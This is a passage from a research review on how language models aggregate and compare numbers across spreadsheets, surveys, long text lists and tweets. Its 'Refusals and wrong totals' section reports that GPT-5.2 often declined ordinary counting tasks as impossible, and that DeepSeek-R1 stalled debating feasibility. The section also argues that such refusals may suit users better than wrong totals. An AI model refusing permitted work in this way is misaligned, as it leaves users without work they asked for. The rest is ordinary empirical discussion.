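Tables of similar size can differ greatly in difficulty. The models averaged 55.2% on one variant of a spreadsheet and 86.2% on another, although both have about 59 companies in five funds. The second has a row of averages under each fund and the first has none, which is a more likely explanation than the one Ravnik and colleagues suggest. They suggest that the first was harder because they had removed the column naming each company's fund, but they had removed it from both variants. With the rows of averages, a model could copy a fund's average instead of calculating it. At most four of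 the 21 questions ask for a fund's average, so copying could explain no more than 19 of the 31 points. The rows also mark where each fund ends, which would help with counts.

Converting the files to text made it harder to tell where each fund ended, because it removed colours, borders, bold type and the extent of merged cells. In one variant, a single merged cell names the fund for all the rows beside it, but after conversion the name appears only in the first row. A person who opened the original would easily see where the fund ended. Another spreadsheet has companies labelled "Fund I & II", so the number of companies in Fund I depends on whether the shared ones count. The models averaged between 49.5% and 56.1% on the three versions of that spreadsheet.

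Ravnik and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the conversion matters. They first say the difficulty of counting probably comes from having to detect fund boundaries in the text. Later they list counting among the failures that suggest a weakness in reasoning, regardless of format. They plan experiments to separate misreading from miscalculation, but until those are done, the counting score combines both kinds of error.

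Files with more companies also tend to have more funds, so it is unclear which of the two makes large files harder. To compute a total for each fund (a grouped sum), the model has to assign each row to a fund and then add up the values for each fund.

The number of rows and the number of groups affect the task differently. Adding 120 rows into one total takes 119 additions. Splitting them into eight groups reduces that to 112, but the model must also assign each row to the right group and get eight totals right instead of one. Someone who needs the total for a single fund would do better to ask for that fund alone.

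### The gain from reasoning mode

Reasoning mode raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%. Out of 501 questions, GPT-5.2 answered 114 more correctly and Claude 68 more. The average response time rose from 3 to 16 seconds for GPT-5.2 and from 7 to 23 seconds for Claude.

GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 1,118 tokens per question with reasoning mode and 106 without it. A hundred tokens leave little room for running totals across eight funds, and the prompt had asked for concise answers. Asking GPT-5.2 to show its working might have recovered some of the gain without reasoning mode, but Ravnik and colleagues used the same minimal prompt throughout. They also point out that vendors bundle other changes with reasoning mode, so they can't attribute the whole gain to the extra working.

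Google's models improved quickly at first, then slowly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025, scored 50.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.8% four months later, and the next two versions added only 3.6 points by February 2026. Even the newest models in the study are well behind the strongest ones of December 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would get a fund's total wrong.

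Because the models did well on single values, Ravnik and colleagues consider asking for every cell separately and leaving the arithmetic to a program. For a spreadsheet with 100 companies and 15 columns, that would take 1,500 requests and about 30 million tokens, and cost roughly $100. They favour one request per company, which would take about 100 requests. They tested neither method, and both still require a model to work out which companies belong to which fund. GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode answered only 74% of the questions about companies per fund correctly.

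A year earlier, models did poorly even on questions labelled as retrieval. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on NumericBench, their 2025 multiple-choice benchmark. Averaged over number lists, share prices and weather, GPT-4o scored 31.5% on retrieval, 42.6% on comparison and 15.2% on summary questions such as counts and averages. DeepSeek-V3 scored 35.2%, 28.4% and 16.6%. Guessing would give 12.5%, so both models were barely better than chance on summary questions. Three undergraduates got everything right.

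Some of NumericBench's retrieval questions require comparing or counting, so the benchmark is weak evidence of a gap between lookup and comparison. GPT-4o did better on comparison than on retrieval because it scored 64.2% on the weather questions.

### Weighted estimates from the American Community Survey

Public statistics often require the extra step of weighting records. The US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey publishes records of individual respondents, each with a weight that is roughly the number of people the respondent represents. To estimate how many residents travel to work by bus, an analyst selects the respondents who do so and adds up their weights. If there are three, with weights of 80, 120 and 200, the estimate is 400 people, but a model that counts the rows will answer three.

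*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes a framework for testing models on this survey, using 35 tasks with validated answers. Dotter and Shao wrote it for Mathematica, a research and consulting company that also advises clients on using AI. Some tasks are descriptive, such as weighted population estimates, and others are causal, which means estimating how much one thing changes another. Dotter and Shao tested each model under two conditions. In one, the model wrote Python code, ran it on the survey data and could refine its work. In the other, it had only its own reasoning, without the data or code.

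*Trusting your LLM*, a Mathematica article by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), reports that models with code got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right. There were only 35 tasks in all, so the best and worst models differed by fewer than six descriptive tasks. The spread was wider on causal tasks. ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right but not every population estimate, even though causal tasks are often more complex. Without data or code, the models' errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion.

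The comparison between the two conditions doesn't show how well models aggregate by reading. A model without the survey records can only recall an answer or guess, whereas the models in FinSheet-Bench had every row in their context. Dotter and Shao used the condition without records mainly to check whether the answers had leaked into the models' training data. The improvement that Mathematica reports comes from data access and code together, so it doesn't measure what code adds for a model that already has the records.

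When errors remained with code, the program had usually selected the wrong people, used the wrong variable or left out the weights. Nigenda and colleagues found that poorly labelled variables and weak documentation made all the models less accurate. For example, if a survey column of household income is labelled only "income", a program might treat it as personal income. It would run without an error message and produce a believable but wrong average, and repeating the calculation would give the same result.

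## What happens when the records are hundreds of documents or messages?

Unlike survey data, a folder of customer messages has no columns. To count the complaints about late delivery, a model first has to read each message and decide whether it is such a complaint. Researchers call this step classification, and they call the category of each text its label.

Small classification errors can distort a count badly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are complaints, and a model correctly classifies 98% of the complaints and the same share of the other messages. It finds 98 of the complaints but also wrongly flags 18 of the other 900 messages. Even if it counts perfectly, it reports 116 complaints, 16% too many.

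Yet classification does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for texts that are easy to classify. In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) gave models long lists of short texts and asked questions about each list as a whole. On lists of 8,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 85.6. On lists of 128,000 tokens, their scores fell to 62.4 and 46.4. Adding the correct label to every text raised scores by at most 10.9 points.

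### App reviews and Dungeons & Dragons

Oolong has a synthetic part and a part based on real transcripts. For the synthetic part, Bertsch and colleagues used ten public collections of labeled short texts, such as app reviews marked positive or negative and news stories sorted by topic. They gave each text a random date and user ID, hid the labels, and joined the texts into lists of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. A list of 8,000 tokens holds about 155 app reviews, and one of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,500.

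Some questions are about the whole list, such as which label is most common. Others are about particular users or changes over time, such as the month in which one label first outnumbered another. The test has 400 questions at each length. To keep classification easy, the researchers removed any text that both GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick misclassified, which was less than 1% of each collection.

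The transcripts come from *Critical Role*, a show in which players improvise a Dungeons & Dragons story for four or five hours an episode. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells by hand, and their records serve as the answer key. One episode averages 55,000 tokens, and the longest inputs contain 24 episodes. A typical question is how many times a character rolled the dice.

Counting rolls requires following the conversation. In one exchange, a player rolls, the group agrees to undo the move, and the player rolls again; the two rolls count as one. In another, a player calls out 10, 16 and 18 while adding up the damage from a single attack. The models don't seem to have memorised the fans' records. When Bertsch and colleagues asked three models 100 of the questions without the transcripts, the best run got six right.

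Answers that name a label, date or user are scored as right or wrong, while numerical answers earn partial credit of 0.75ⁿ, where n is the size of the error. An error of one scores 0.75, an error of two scores 0.56, and an error of ten scores 0.06.

This rule doesn't adjust for the length of the list, so the same percentage error loses more credit on a longer one. An error of 1% is one or two reviews out of 155, which still gets more than half the credit, but it is 25 reviews out of 2,500, which gets almost none. Some of the decline with length therefore comes from the scoring rule, though probably not most of it, because only a minority of the question templates ask for a number.

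### Scores at longer lengths

| Model | Synthetic, 8K tokens | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | One episode (55K) | Three episodes (175K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
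| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Of the 20 models in the revised version of Oolong, only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50 on synthetic lists of 128,000 tokens. As the lists grew longer, GPT-5 went from 11 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 to slightly behind it. Bertsch and colleagues found that models did worst on questions about time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored low for separate reasons, explained below.

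Oolong doesn't compare these questions with simple lookups at the same length, but Sandlund (2026) does so for GPT-5.4 in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, using Oolong's synthetic questions and RULER, an older benchmark that consists mostly of finding stated facts in long texts. Between 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, the model's RULER score stayed between 93% and 95%, while its Oolong score fell from 72% to 48%. Sandlund used only 30 Oolong questions per length, so the drop is about seven questions. But the score fell at four of the five increases in length, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

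### Adding the correct labels

In one Oolong experiment, Bertsch and colleagues tested whether classification causes the errors by writing the correct label beside each text. The models then only had to find the relevant texts and count them. This raised four models' scores by 0.8 to 10.9 points.

Most of the errors must arise in picking out the relevant texts or in combining them, rather than in classifying them. If misclassification were the main problem, the labels would have helped more with longer lists, where more texts would be misclassified, but the gains weren't consistently larger there. The labels should also have helped a weak model more than a strong one, but GPT-5-nano gained no more than GPT-5.

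This result depends partly on the choice of texts and questions. The researchers removed texts that were hard to classify. A model can also answer many of the questions correctly even if it misclassifies some texts. If 1,500 of 2,500 reviews are positive, a model could misclassify 20 and still identify the more common label. A manager who needs the exact number of complaints has no such margin for error. Bertsch and colleagues don't report the gain separately for questions with numerical answers.

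Some questions about the transcripts require knowledge of the game. Giving the models a list of spell levels or types of dice roll raised GPT-5's score on single episodes by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6.

### Leases, field reports and staff evaluations

Many business documents explicitly state the facts that a count depends on. A lease, for example, names the landlord and the rent, so a model doesn't have to judge what kind of text it is reading. Roig (2025) tested models on such documents with a benchmark called RIKER in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*.

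Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, first filled a database with invented people, properties and contracts. A program then turned the entries into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, using templates with varied wording. Because the documents were generated from the database, queries to it could supply the correct answers. About half the questions concern a single document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Another 40% require several documents, such as counting a landlord's leases or adding up their rents. The rest ask about things that aren't in the documents.

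The table gives the percentage of correct answers for single documents, then for aggregation. Roig's aggregation category also includes comparisons and lists.

| Model | 110 documents (32K tokens) | 369 documents (128K) | 637 documents (200K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4 / 92.6 | 94.0 / 80.8 | 88.8 / 59.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2 / 95.5 | 92.3 / 75.5 | 83.5 / 55.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 84.5 / 86.6 | 87.6 / 70.6 | 81.4 / 55.2 |
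| Mistral-Large-3 | 90.2 / 85.5 | 89.4 / 61.3 | 80.5 / 52.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 86.6 / 87.5 | 83.4 / 51.9 | 75.5 / 46.9 |

With 369 documents, all 24 models tested did worse on aggregation than on extraction, and with 637 documents, so did all 11 models tested. In the smallest set, which contains only ten leases, nine of the 33 models did better on aggregation, so Roig's conclusion that aggregation lags behind extraction in every model doesn't hold there. A model counting one landlord's leases in that set never has to count past ten.

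The gap is unlikely to be specific to one set of documents. Roig generated three more sets of about the same size as the 369-document one and ran four models on them. The overall scores of the two best models varied by only 1.5 points across the four sets. All the models in the study have downloadable weights and date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher. Even so, the results suggest that a good score on single leases or a small folder does not reliably predict how a model will handle several hundred documents.

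### Up to a thousand tweets

Social media posts are harder to classify than Oolong's texts because they often contain sarcasm, mixed feelings and implied opinions. In *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 11 models on samples of 10 to 1,000 tweets. Their 470 questions cover topics such as sentiment, emotion and hate speech. The models had to answer with only a yes, a no, a number or a percentage.

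The three proprietary models (GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast) were good at detecting whether a category was present. They averaged between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the type of data, while always giving the same answer would score about 0.34. They did worse on what Shi and colleagues call comparison, averaging between 0.55 and 0.68, while tossing a coin would score close to 0.5. A typical comparison question is whether negative posts make up less than 30% of the total. Answering it requires a count, so these questions are closer to aggregation than to finding the highest reading in a chart.

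For numerical answers, Shi and colleagues divided each error by the number of posts, then averaged the results in a way that gives large errors extra weight. The proprietary models scored between 0.25 and 0.28 on counting questions, which would be an error of at least 250 on a sample of 1,000 tweets. GPT-5.4-Mini's numerical answers were less accurate than a constant guess on two of the eight datasets. Replies in the wrong format made some of the scores worse.

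Numerical errors grew in every group of models once the sample exceeded 500 tweets. A constant rate of misclassification can't explain this, because a model that wrongly labels one tweet in ten as negative overcounts by 10% of the sample, whether it contains 100 tweets or 1,000. Either the models got worse at counting or they classified tweets less accurately in longer lists. The study didn't test the models on tweets with the labels supplied, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

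We can't infer much from these results about the best available tools, because Shi and colleagues chose cheaper models, turned off reasoning and provided no code execution. They say the scores are probably a lower bound. But a hurried user might work in a similar way, pasting in 800 comments and asking for a single number.

### Runs that end without an answer

Letting a model reason first can also make it reach its output limit before it gives an answer, as happened with some models. To count positive reviews, for example, a model might write a label for each review and then count the positive labels. At ten tokens per review, 2,500 reviews would take 25,000 tokens, before any double-checking.

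When Bertsch and colleagues tested models on synthetic lists of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer to 64% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro returned none to 45%. Both models can read lists four times as long, but they exceeded their output limits, and Google's interface returns nothing when that happens. These runs scored zero, so Gemini 3 Pro could have scored at most 55 out of 100 at this length, even if all its other answers were correct. On lists twice as long, only 11.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's runs hit the limit, and the researchers don't know why. Neither model had this problem with the transcripts, where far fewer lines matter to the answer.

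DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing on the synthetic lists, although it scored 47.9 on single episodes. In a sample of 2,400 of its reasoning records, 56.3% contained no answer, and in 26.6% the model debated whether the task was possible. Bertsch and colleagues say they gave every model its maximum output, but one example they print breaks off at the 20th of 21 pairs of sentences. The model wrote only a few sentences about each pair shown, so its output should have been far below the limit. R1's scores may therefore reflect a restriction in the test as much as a weakness in the model.

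Extra reasoning had mixed effects even when a model finished. A high reasoning setting helped GPT-5-nano on short lists but made little difference on lists longer than 64,000 tokens. Among lists of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong more often when it reasoned longer, perhaps because harder questions need more reasoning.

Roig also found that some runs reached the output limit, almost all of them on aggregation questions. With 637 documents, this happened to 13.3% of Qwen3-Next-80B's aggregation answers and 37% of those from a much smaller Qwen model. Qwen3-Coder-480B never reached the limit, but its aggregation score still fell from 86.6% to 55.2%.

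### Refusals and wrong totals

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but scored much lower on the synthetic lists, mainly because it often declined to try, describing the task as impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues report, GPT-5 attempted 83% of questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and got 52.8% right. For every 100 questions, that works out as follows:

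| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 15 | 68 |

Oolong gives a refusal the same score as a badly wrong answer, so GPT-5 scores much higher than GPT-5.2. A user might still prefer GPT-5.2, because after a refusal they know the count is missing and can split up the list, ask for a program or count by hand. A wrong total may go into a report without anyone noticing.

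The choice between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 depends on how much harm a wrong count does. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gives 20 more right answers and 31 more wrong answers than GPT-5.2. If refusals do no harm, GPT-5.2 is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5 might be more useful for getting a rough idea of what customers are discussing, but it would not be for counting the patients who reported a side effect.

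An attempt by GPT-5.2 to answer is still weak evidence that the answer is right, since nearly half of its attempts were wrong. Bertsch and colleagues think its score would improve, perhaps substantially, if it attempted more questions. They are probably right, but it would also produce more wrong totals.

If a model refuses or doesn't finish its run, a person reading the reply can see that there is no answer, although an unfinished run takes longer and costs more than a refusal. If software instead extracts the number and records a missing answer as zero, a refusal or an unfinished run produces a wrong total.

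### Searching the transcripts instead of reading them

In a test by Bertsch and colleagues, GPT-5 did worse when it searched for relevant lines than when it read the whole transcript, even though much of an episode has nothing to do with dice or spells. They built a GPT-5 agent that could search individual lines of dialogue by keyword and run code, with up to five steps per question. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading the transcript directly for one episode, and 18 points lower for two.

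A keyword search works for a lookup, which needs only one good match, but it can miss records that a count must include. For example, a player who rolls the dice may say only "17 plus six". A search for "roll" would miss that line and return others in which the players merely discuss rolling. Five steps also leave little chance to try other search terms.

### Newer models on Oolong

In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, scored 64% on 50 synthetic Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens when it read the list directly. That is well above GPT-5's 46.4 but close to the 62.4 of Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in 2025. With only 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 76%, so the result is too uncertain to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Gemini 3 Pro. Pham and colleagues didn't test Claude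 Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later.

Unlike the search agent on the transcripts, all four agent systems that Pham and colleagues tried on the synthetic lists did better than direct reading, scoring from 70% to 86%. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also improved on the synthetic questions, from 59.2% to 71.8%, when it worked as a coding agent. A synthetic list is easier to divide because a model can classify each review separately, and a program can then count the labels. In a transcript, whether a roll counts may depend on what another player says several lines later.

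## Why do models misjudge which number is larger?

To find the highest reading in a chart, a model has to judge repeatedly which of two numbers is larger. Models seem to do this reliably when both numbers are in the same notation. Yuchi and colleagues report that the models they tested made no errors on such pairs. But when one number was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580, seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50% to 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). GPT-4.1 scored 94.2% and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%.

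The perfect score on ordinary pairs appears only in a footnote that doesn't give the number of pairs, but other evidence supports it. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B every possible pair of different two-digit numbers in both orders. The model named the larger number in all 8,010 questions.

### Mixed notation

The mixed test had 1,600 pairs of two- to nine-digit numbers. Each prompt contained one solved example followed by the question. The GPT models had instructions to reply with only a number, so they couldn't first write out 5.7 × 10² as 570.

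Some of the low scores have little to do with the size of the numbers. Llama 2 and Mistral, which scored 50.8% and 50.0%, almost always picked the number in the same position. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama 2 switched to the other position, so it was copying the position of the example's answer. All the models improved when given up to five examples, but the small models were still close to guessing when the numbers were within about 7% of each other. The two GPT models got 75% to 85% of those pairs right.

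Yuchi and colleagues then looked for the correct answer inside the small models. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to see what information they hold. Here, the probe was a classifier that multiplied each activation at the end of the question by a weight and added up the results. If the total was above a cutoff, it predicted that the first number was larger. The researchers set the weights using 8,000 training pairs and tested the probe on new ones.

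The probes ordered 93.5% to 98.9% of pairs correctly. The table compares the probes with the models' own answers, before and after fine-tuning (all figures are percentages).

| Model | Answers after one example | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
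| OLMo 2 (7B) | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (7B) | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

A second kind of probe estimated the size of each number separately, with a typical error of 2.3% for Mistral. Comparing the two estimates identified the larger number when the numbers were far apart, but was no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other. For four of the seven models, the classifier did much better on close pairs than this comparison did, which suggests that their activations contain the result of a comparison as well as the two sizes.

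Yuchi and colleagues conclude that models encode more about numbers than their answers show. The comparison favored the probes, which learned from 8,000 pairs, while the models were given one example. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 pairs, the models' average score rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, and the gap between the probes and the answers fell from 39 points to five. So these models could learn the task quickly, and most of their original errors don't reflect a lasting inability to judge which number is larger.

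The researchers also fine-tuned the models and a probe together, penalising both wrong answers and activations from which the probe couldn't read the right order. This raised the average to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues take the gain as evidence that better internal representations produce better answers. They may be right, but some of the gain could come from extra practice, because the probe's training signal is also the correct answer to the same question.

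A more basic limit is that probes show what information is present but not whether the model uses it, as Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't change the activations while a model was answering to see whether its answer changed. They also couldn't probe GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't release its activations.

### How Qwen2.5 compares two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues did make such changes. They worked out how Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, completes the sentence "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The process has four steps:

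1. **Encoding each number.** Qwen2.5 reads one digit at a time, so the size of a number is only available at its last digit. By layer 13, the activations there represent the size as a distance along one direction: the larger the number, the further along it lies.
2. **Bringing the two together.** In layer 14, an attention head (a component that copies information from one place in the text to another) copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The model adds the two representations. Their directions are almost at right angles, so both sizes can still be recovered from the sum, like the two coordinates of a point on a map.
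3. **Comparing them.** Six neurons in layer 14 each respond to a limited range of numbers or compare numbers within that range. Six more in layer 15 combine these partial results into a verdict that holds for the whole range.
4. **Reading off the answer.** The verdict is a position, first or second, rather than a value. The model then writes the number at that position.

The evidence for the last step comes from transplanting activations between runs. In one test, Hindupur and colleagues ran the model on 99 and 61, where the first number is larger, and then on 12 and 61, where the second is. In the second run, they replaced the activation for 12 along the size direction with the one for 99. The model then answered 12. If it had passed on the value itself, it would have answered 99. Such transplants changed the answer as predicted in 94% of 400 tests.

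With three numbers, the model also records at the second and third whether that number is the largest so far. Before the model answers, an attention head in layer 20 focuses on the position of the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model finds this position by checking the records from last to first and stopping at the first "yes". For the six blood-pressure readings 128, 119, 142, 97, 88 and 135, it would stop at 142, the largest. The researchers tested lists of up to 20 two-digit numbers and describe the model as very good at finding the maximum, but they traced the mechanism only for two and three numbers.

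This account describes how one small model gets an easy task right. The transplants show that these components are enough to change the answer, but the model may have other ways of reaching it. The account suggests that mixed notation could cause errors at the third step, which needs both sizes to be on a common scale. A size probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on ordinary decimals worked much less well on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation did even worse on decimals. If a model represents the two notations along somewhat different directions, a comparison that works for 570 and 580 might fail for 5.7 × 10² and 580. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

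### Numbers with units

Records mix units more often than notations. One weight may be in kilograms and the next in pounds, or one dose in grams and another in milligrams. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart but much less accurate when they were close. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system.

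The models seem to compare lengths by weighing two separate cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. This is cruder than converting to a common unit, as a person might do by changing 1.2 m to 120 cm before comparing it with 110 cm. For 3 km and 2 m, both cues point to 3 km. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the cues conflict because the larger number has the smaller unit. These two lengths differ by only 9%, so a small error in weighing the cues gives the wrong answer.

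To test this, Sasaki and colleagues used simple formulas to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B would prefer one quantity to the other. On length questions, the true difference between the quantities explained 69% of the variation in its preferences. A formula that used only the two cues, and not the size of either difference, explained 82%. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained 2% and the cues explained 76%. The 2% is low partly because the true differences in that group are all small, but the 76% is hard to explain if the model was converting units accurately.

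These models gave short answers without showing any working, so the result is weak evidence about models that write out the conversion. It also doesn't apply to a column whose values all have the same unit, because the unit then gives no cue about which value is larger and the answer depends only on the numbers. The safest approach is therefore to convert all the values to one unit before asking a model to compare them.

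### When the numbers come from memory

Some questions give only names and leave the model to supply the numbers, as in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models such questions about rivers, cities, buildings and seven other categories, and also asked for each number separately. Comparing those numbers gave the right answer more often than the models' direct choices did, so the choices often contradicted numbers the models could supply.

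Lehmann and colleagues identified three biases in the models' choices. To separate these biases from each other and from real knowledge, they selected questions so that each bias favored the right answer exactly half the time, whichever answers the other two favored.

- **Order of mention** had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured.
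- **Popularity** made models more likely to choose the better-known item. They were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the better-known item was also the larger.
- **Word association** had a slightly weaker effect. It favours a name that tends to appear in similar contexts to words such as "longest" or "tallest".

The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied on their recalled numbers more when those numbers were accurate. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not, which helps explain why some of them chose worse than much larger models despite recalling numbers better. Letting Qwen3 models reason first raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points. But in some of the reasoning, the model chose an answer before recalling any numbers and then produced figures to support it.

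Patient readings and ledger rows are different because the numbers are in the text. If a table lists the number of beds in each hospital, a model doesn't need to guess that a famous hospital has more. Popularity could still influence the answer in a table of well-known companies, and order of mention could do so in any comparison, but Lehmann and colleagues didn't test questions that supplied the numbers.

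### 9.11 and 9.9

The best-known error of this kind is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which Ni attributes to tokenization. Many models split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens ranks 9.11 higher because 11 is larger than 9.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8, reasons that "11 is greater than 8", and picks 9.11. But Qwen2.5 splits 11 into two separate tokens, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026). The model treated the digits after the decimal point as a whole number even though its tokenizer separates every digit.

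Having a single token for 11 doesn't always lead to the error either. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tested Llama 3.1 (8B), which has single tokens for both 11 and 12. In a question-and-answer format, the model said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, but it correctly chose 8.7 over 8.12, where it could have made the same mistake. In a simpler format, it got both right. Sandoval reports a thousand trials for each format on 9.8 and 9.11, but the model always chose its most likely next token, so these are closer to one repeated observation than to a thousand independent ones. The model got two of the study's five pairs wrong in the question-and-answer format, and both included a number ending in .11. Perhaps this is because such numbers are common as dates, section numbers and software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, but five pairs are too few to tell.

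Tokenization could also affect judgements of size by splitting similar numbers differently. Ni points out that some tokenizers keep 12345 whole but split 12346 into 123 and 46, which makes it harder for a model to learn what each digit is worth. This is less of a problem for model families that split numbers by a fixed rule, such as Qwen and Llama 3. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which models did better at arithmetic with one token per digit, although this doesn't show that they would also compare numbers better. Tokenization also doesn't fully explain how models represent size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* reports a similar break between 9 and 10 in the activations of every model tested, including Llama 3, which uses one token for each of those numbers.

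Ni tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, on numbers of increasing length. Claude kept its accuracy above 90% on much longer decimals than the other two, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. Ni attributes such differences to the tokenizers, but the models also differ in many other ways. The tests covered decimals in general rather than 9.11 and 9.9. The results suggest that long decimals are now the main difficulty.

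A model that writes out its working can avoid the error by adding a zero to the shorter decimal. In an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters rewrites 8.9 as 8.90 and correctly finds it larger than 8.11. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9 is therefore a poor test of whether a current model can be trusted with a table.

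### How much of the failure on records comes from judging pairs?

No study has measured how many errors on records come from comparing two numbers and how many come from searching, so the estimates here are inferences. The readings in a patient's chart nearly always share one notation and one unit, and models made no errors on pairs of numbers that did. If Yuchi and colleagues tested 1,600 such pairs, the size of their mixed test, a true error rate above about 0.2% would probably have produced at least one error.

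Finding the highest of nine readings takes eight comparisons. If a model got 0.2% of comparisons wrong, it would make at least one error in 1.6% of charts. With 50 readings, which take 49 comparisons, it would make at least one error in about 9%. An error rate too small to notice on single pairs could therefore matter in a long list, but it would lower a model's accuracy on charts of nine readings by less than two percentage points.

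The losses on patient records were often much larger. Llama 3.1 (8B) found the first reading below a threshold only 21% of the time. Errors on single judgements could explain that result over nine records only if the model got about one judgement in six wrong. That is very unlikely if it makes no errors on pairs, so most of its failures must come from other parts of the task or from the format of its answers.

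In a second check, GPT-4.1-mini's comparison score fell by 12 points when Nguyen and colleagues reworded the same readings as clinical notes. Almost all the numbers to compare stayed the same, so difficulty judging which of two numbers is larger can't explain much of the drop.

Finding the first reading below a threshold also requires more than a running maximum. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 finds a maximum by marking candidates as it reads and then looking for the most recent mark. If a model did the same with readings below 100, it would return the last one in the six blood-pressure readings, 88, instead of the first, 97. The position of the question could also matter. In the prompts Hindupur and colleagues used, "The maximum of" came before the numbers, so the model could compare them as it read. If a user pastes in a chart and then asks about a threshold, the model processes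 the readings before it reaches the question. Both ideas are speculative, but researchers could test them by moving the question and checking which wrong readings the models choose.

Ni's results also suggest that a model's accuracy in comparing two numbers doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on lists. On one set of questions about lists of numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 33.9%, although Claude did better at comparing long decimals. The gap is so large that the format of the answers might explain part of it. The low sorting scores on private-equity spreadsheets are just as hard to trace to errors in comparing pairs.

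Errors in comparing two numbers probably matter more when records mix units or notations, such as a ledger with both "$1.2m" and "$950,000". To measure what share of wrong answers these errors cause, researchers could take each case where a model names the wrong record as the highest, show it only that value and the correct one, and ask which is larger. If the model answers correctly, the original error probably came from searching the records.

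## Why do counts and totals fail as records multiply?

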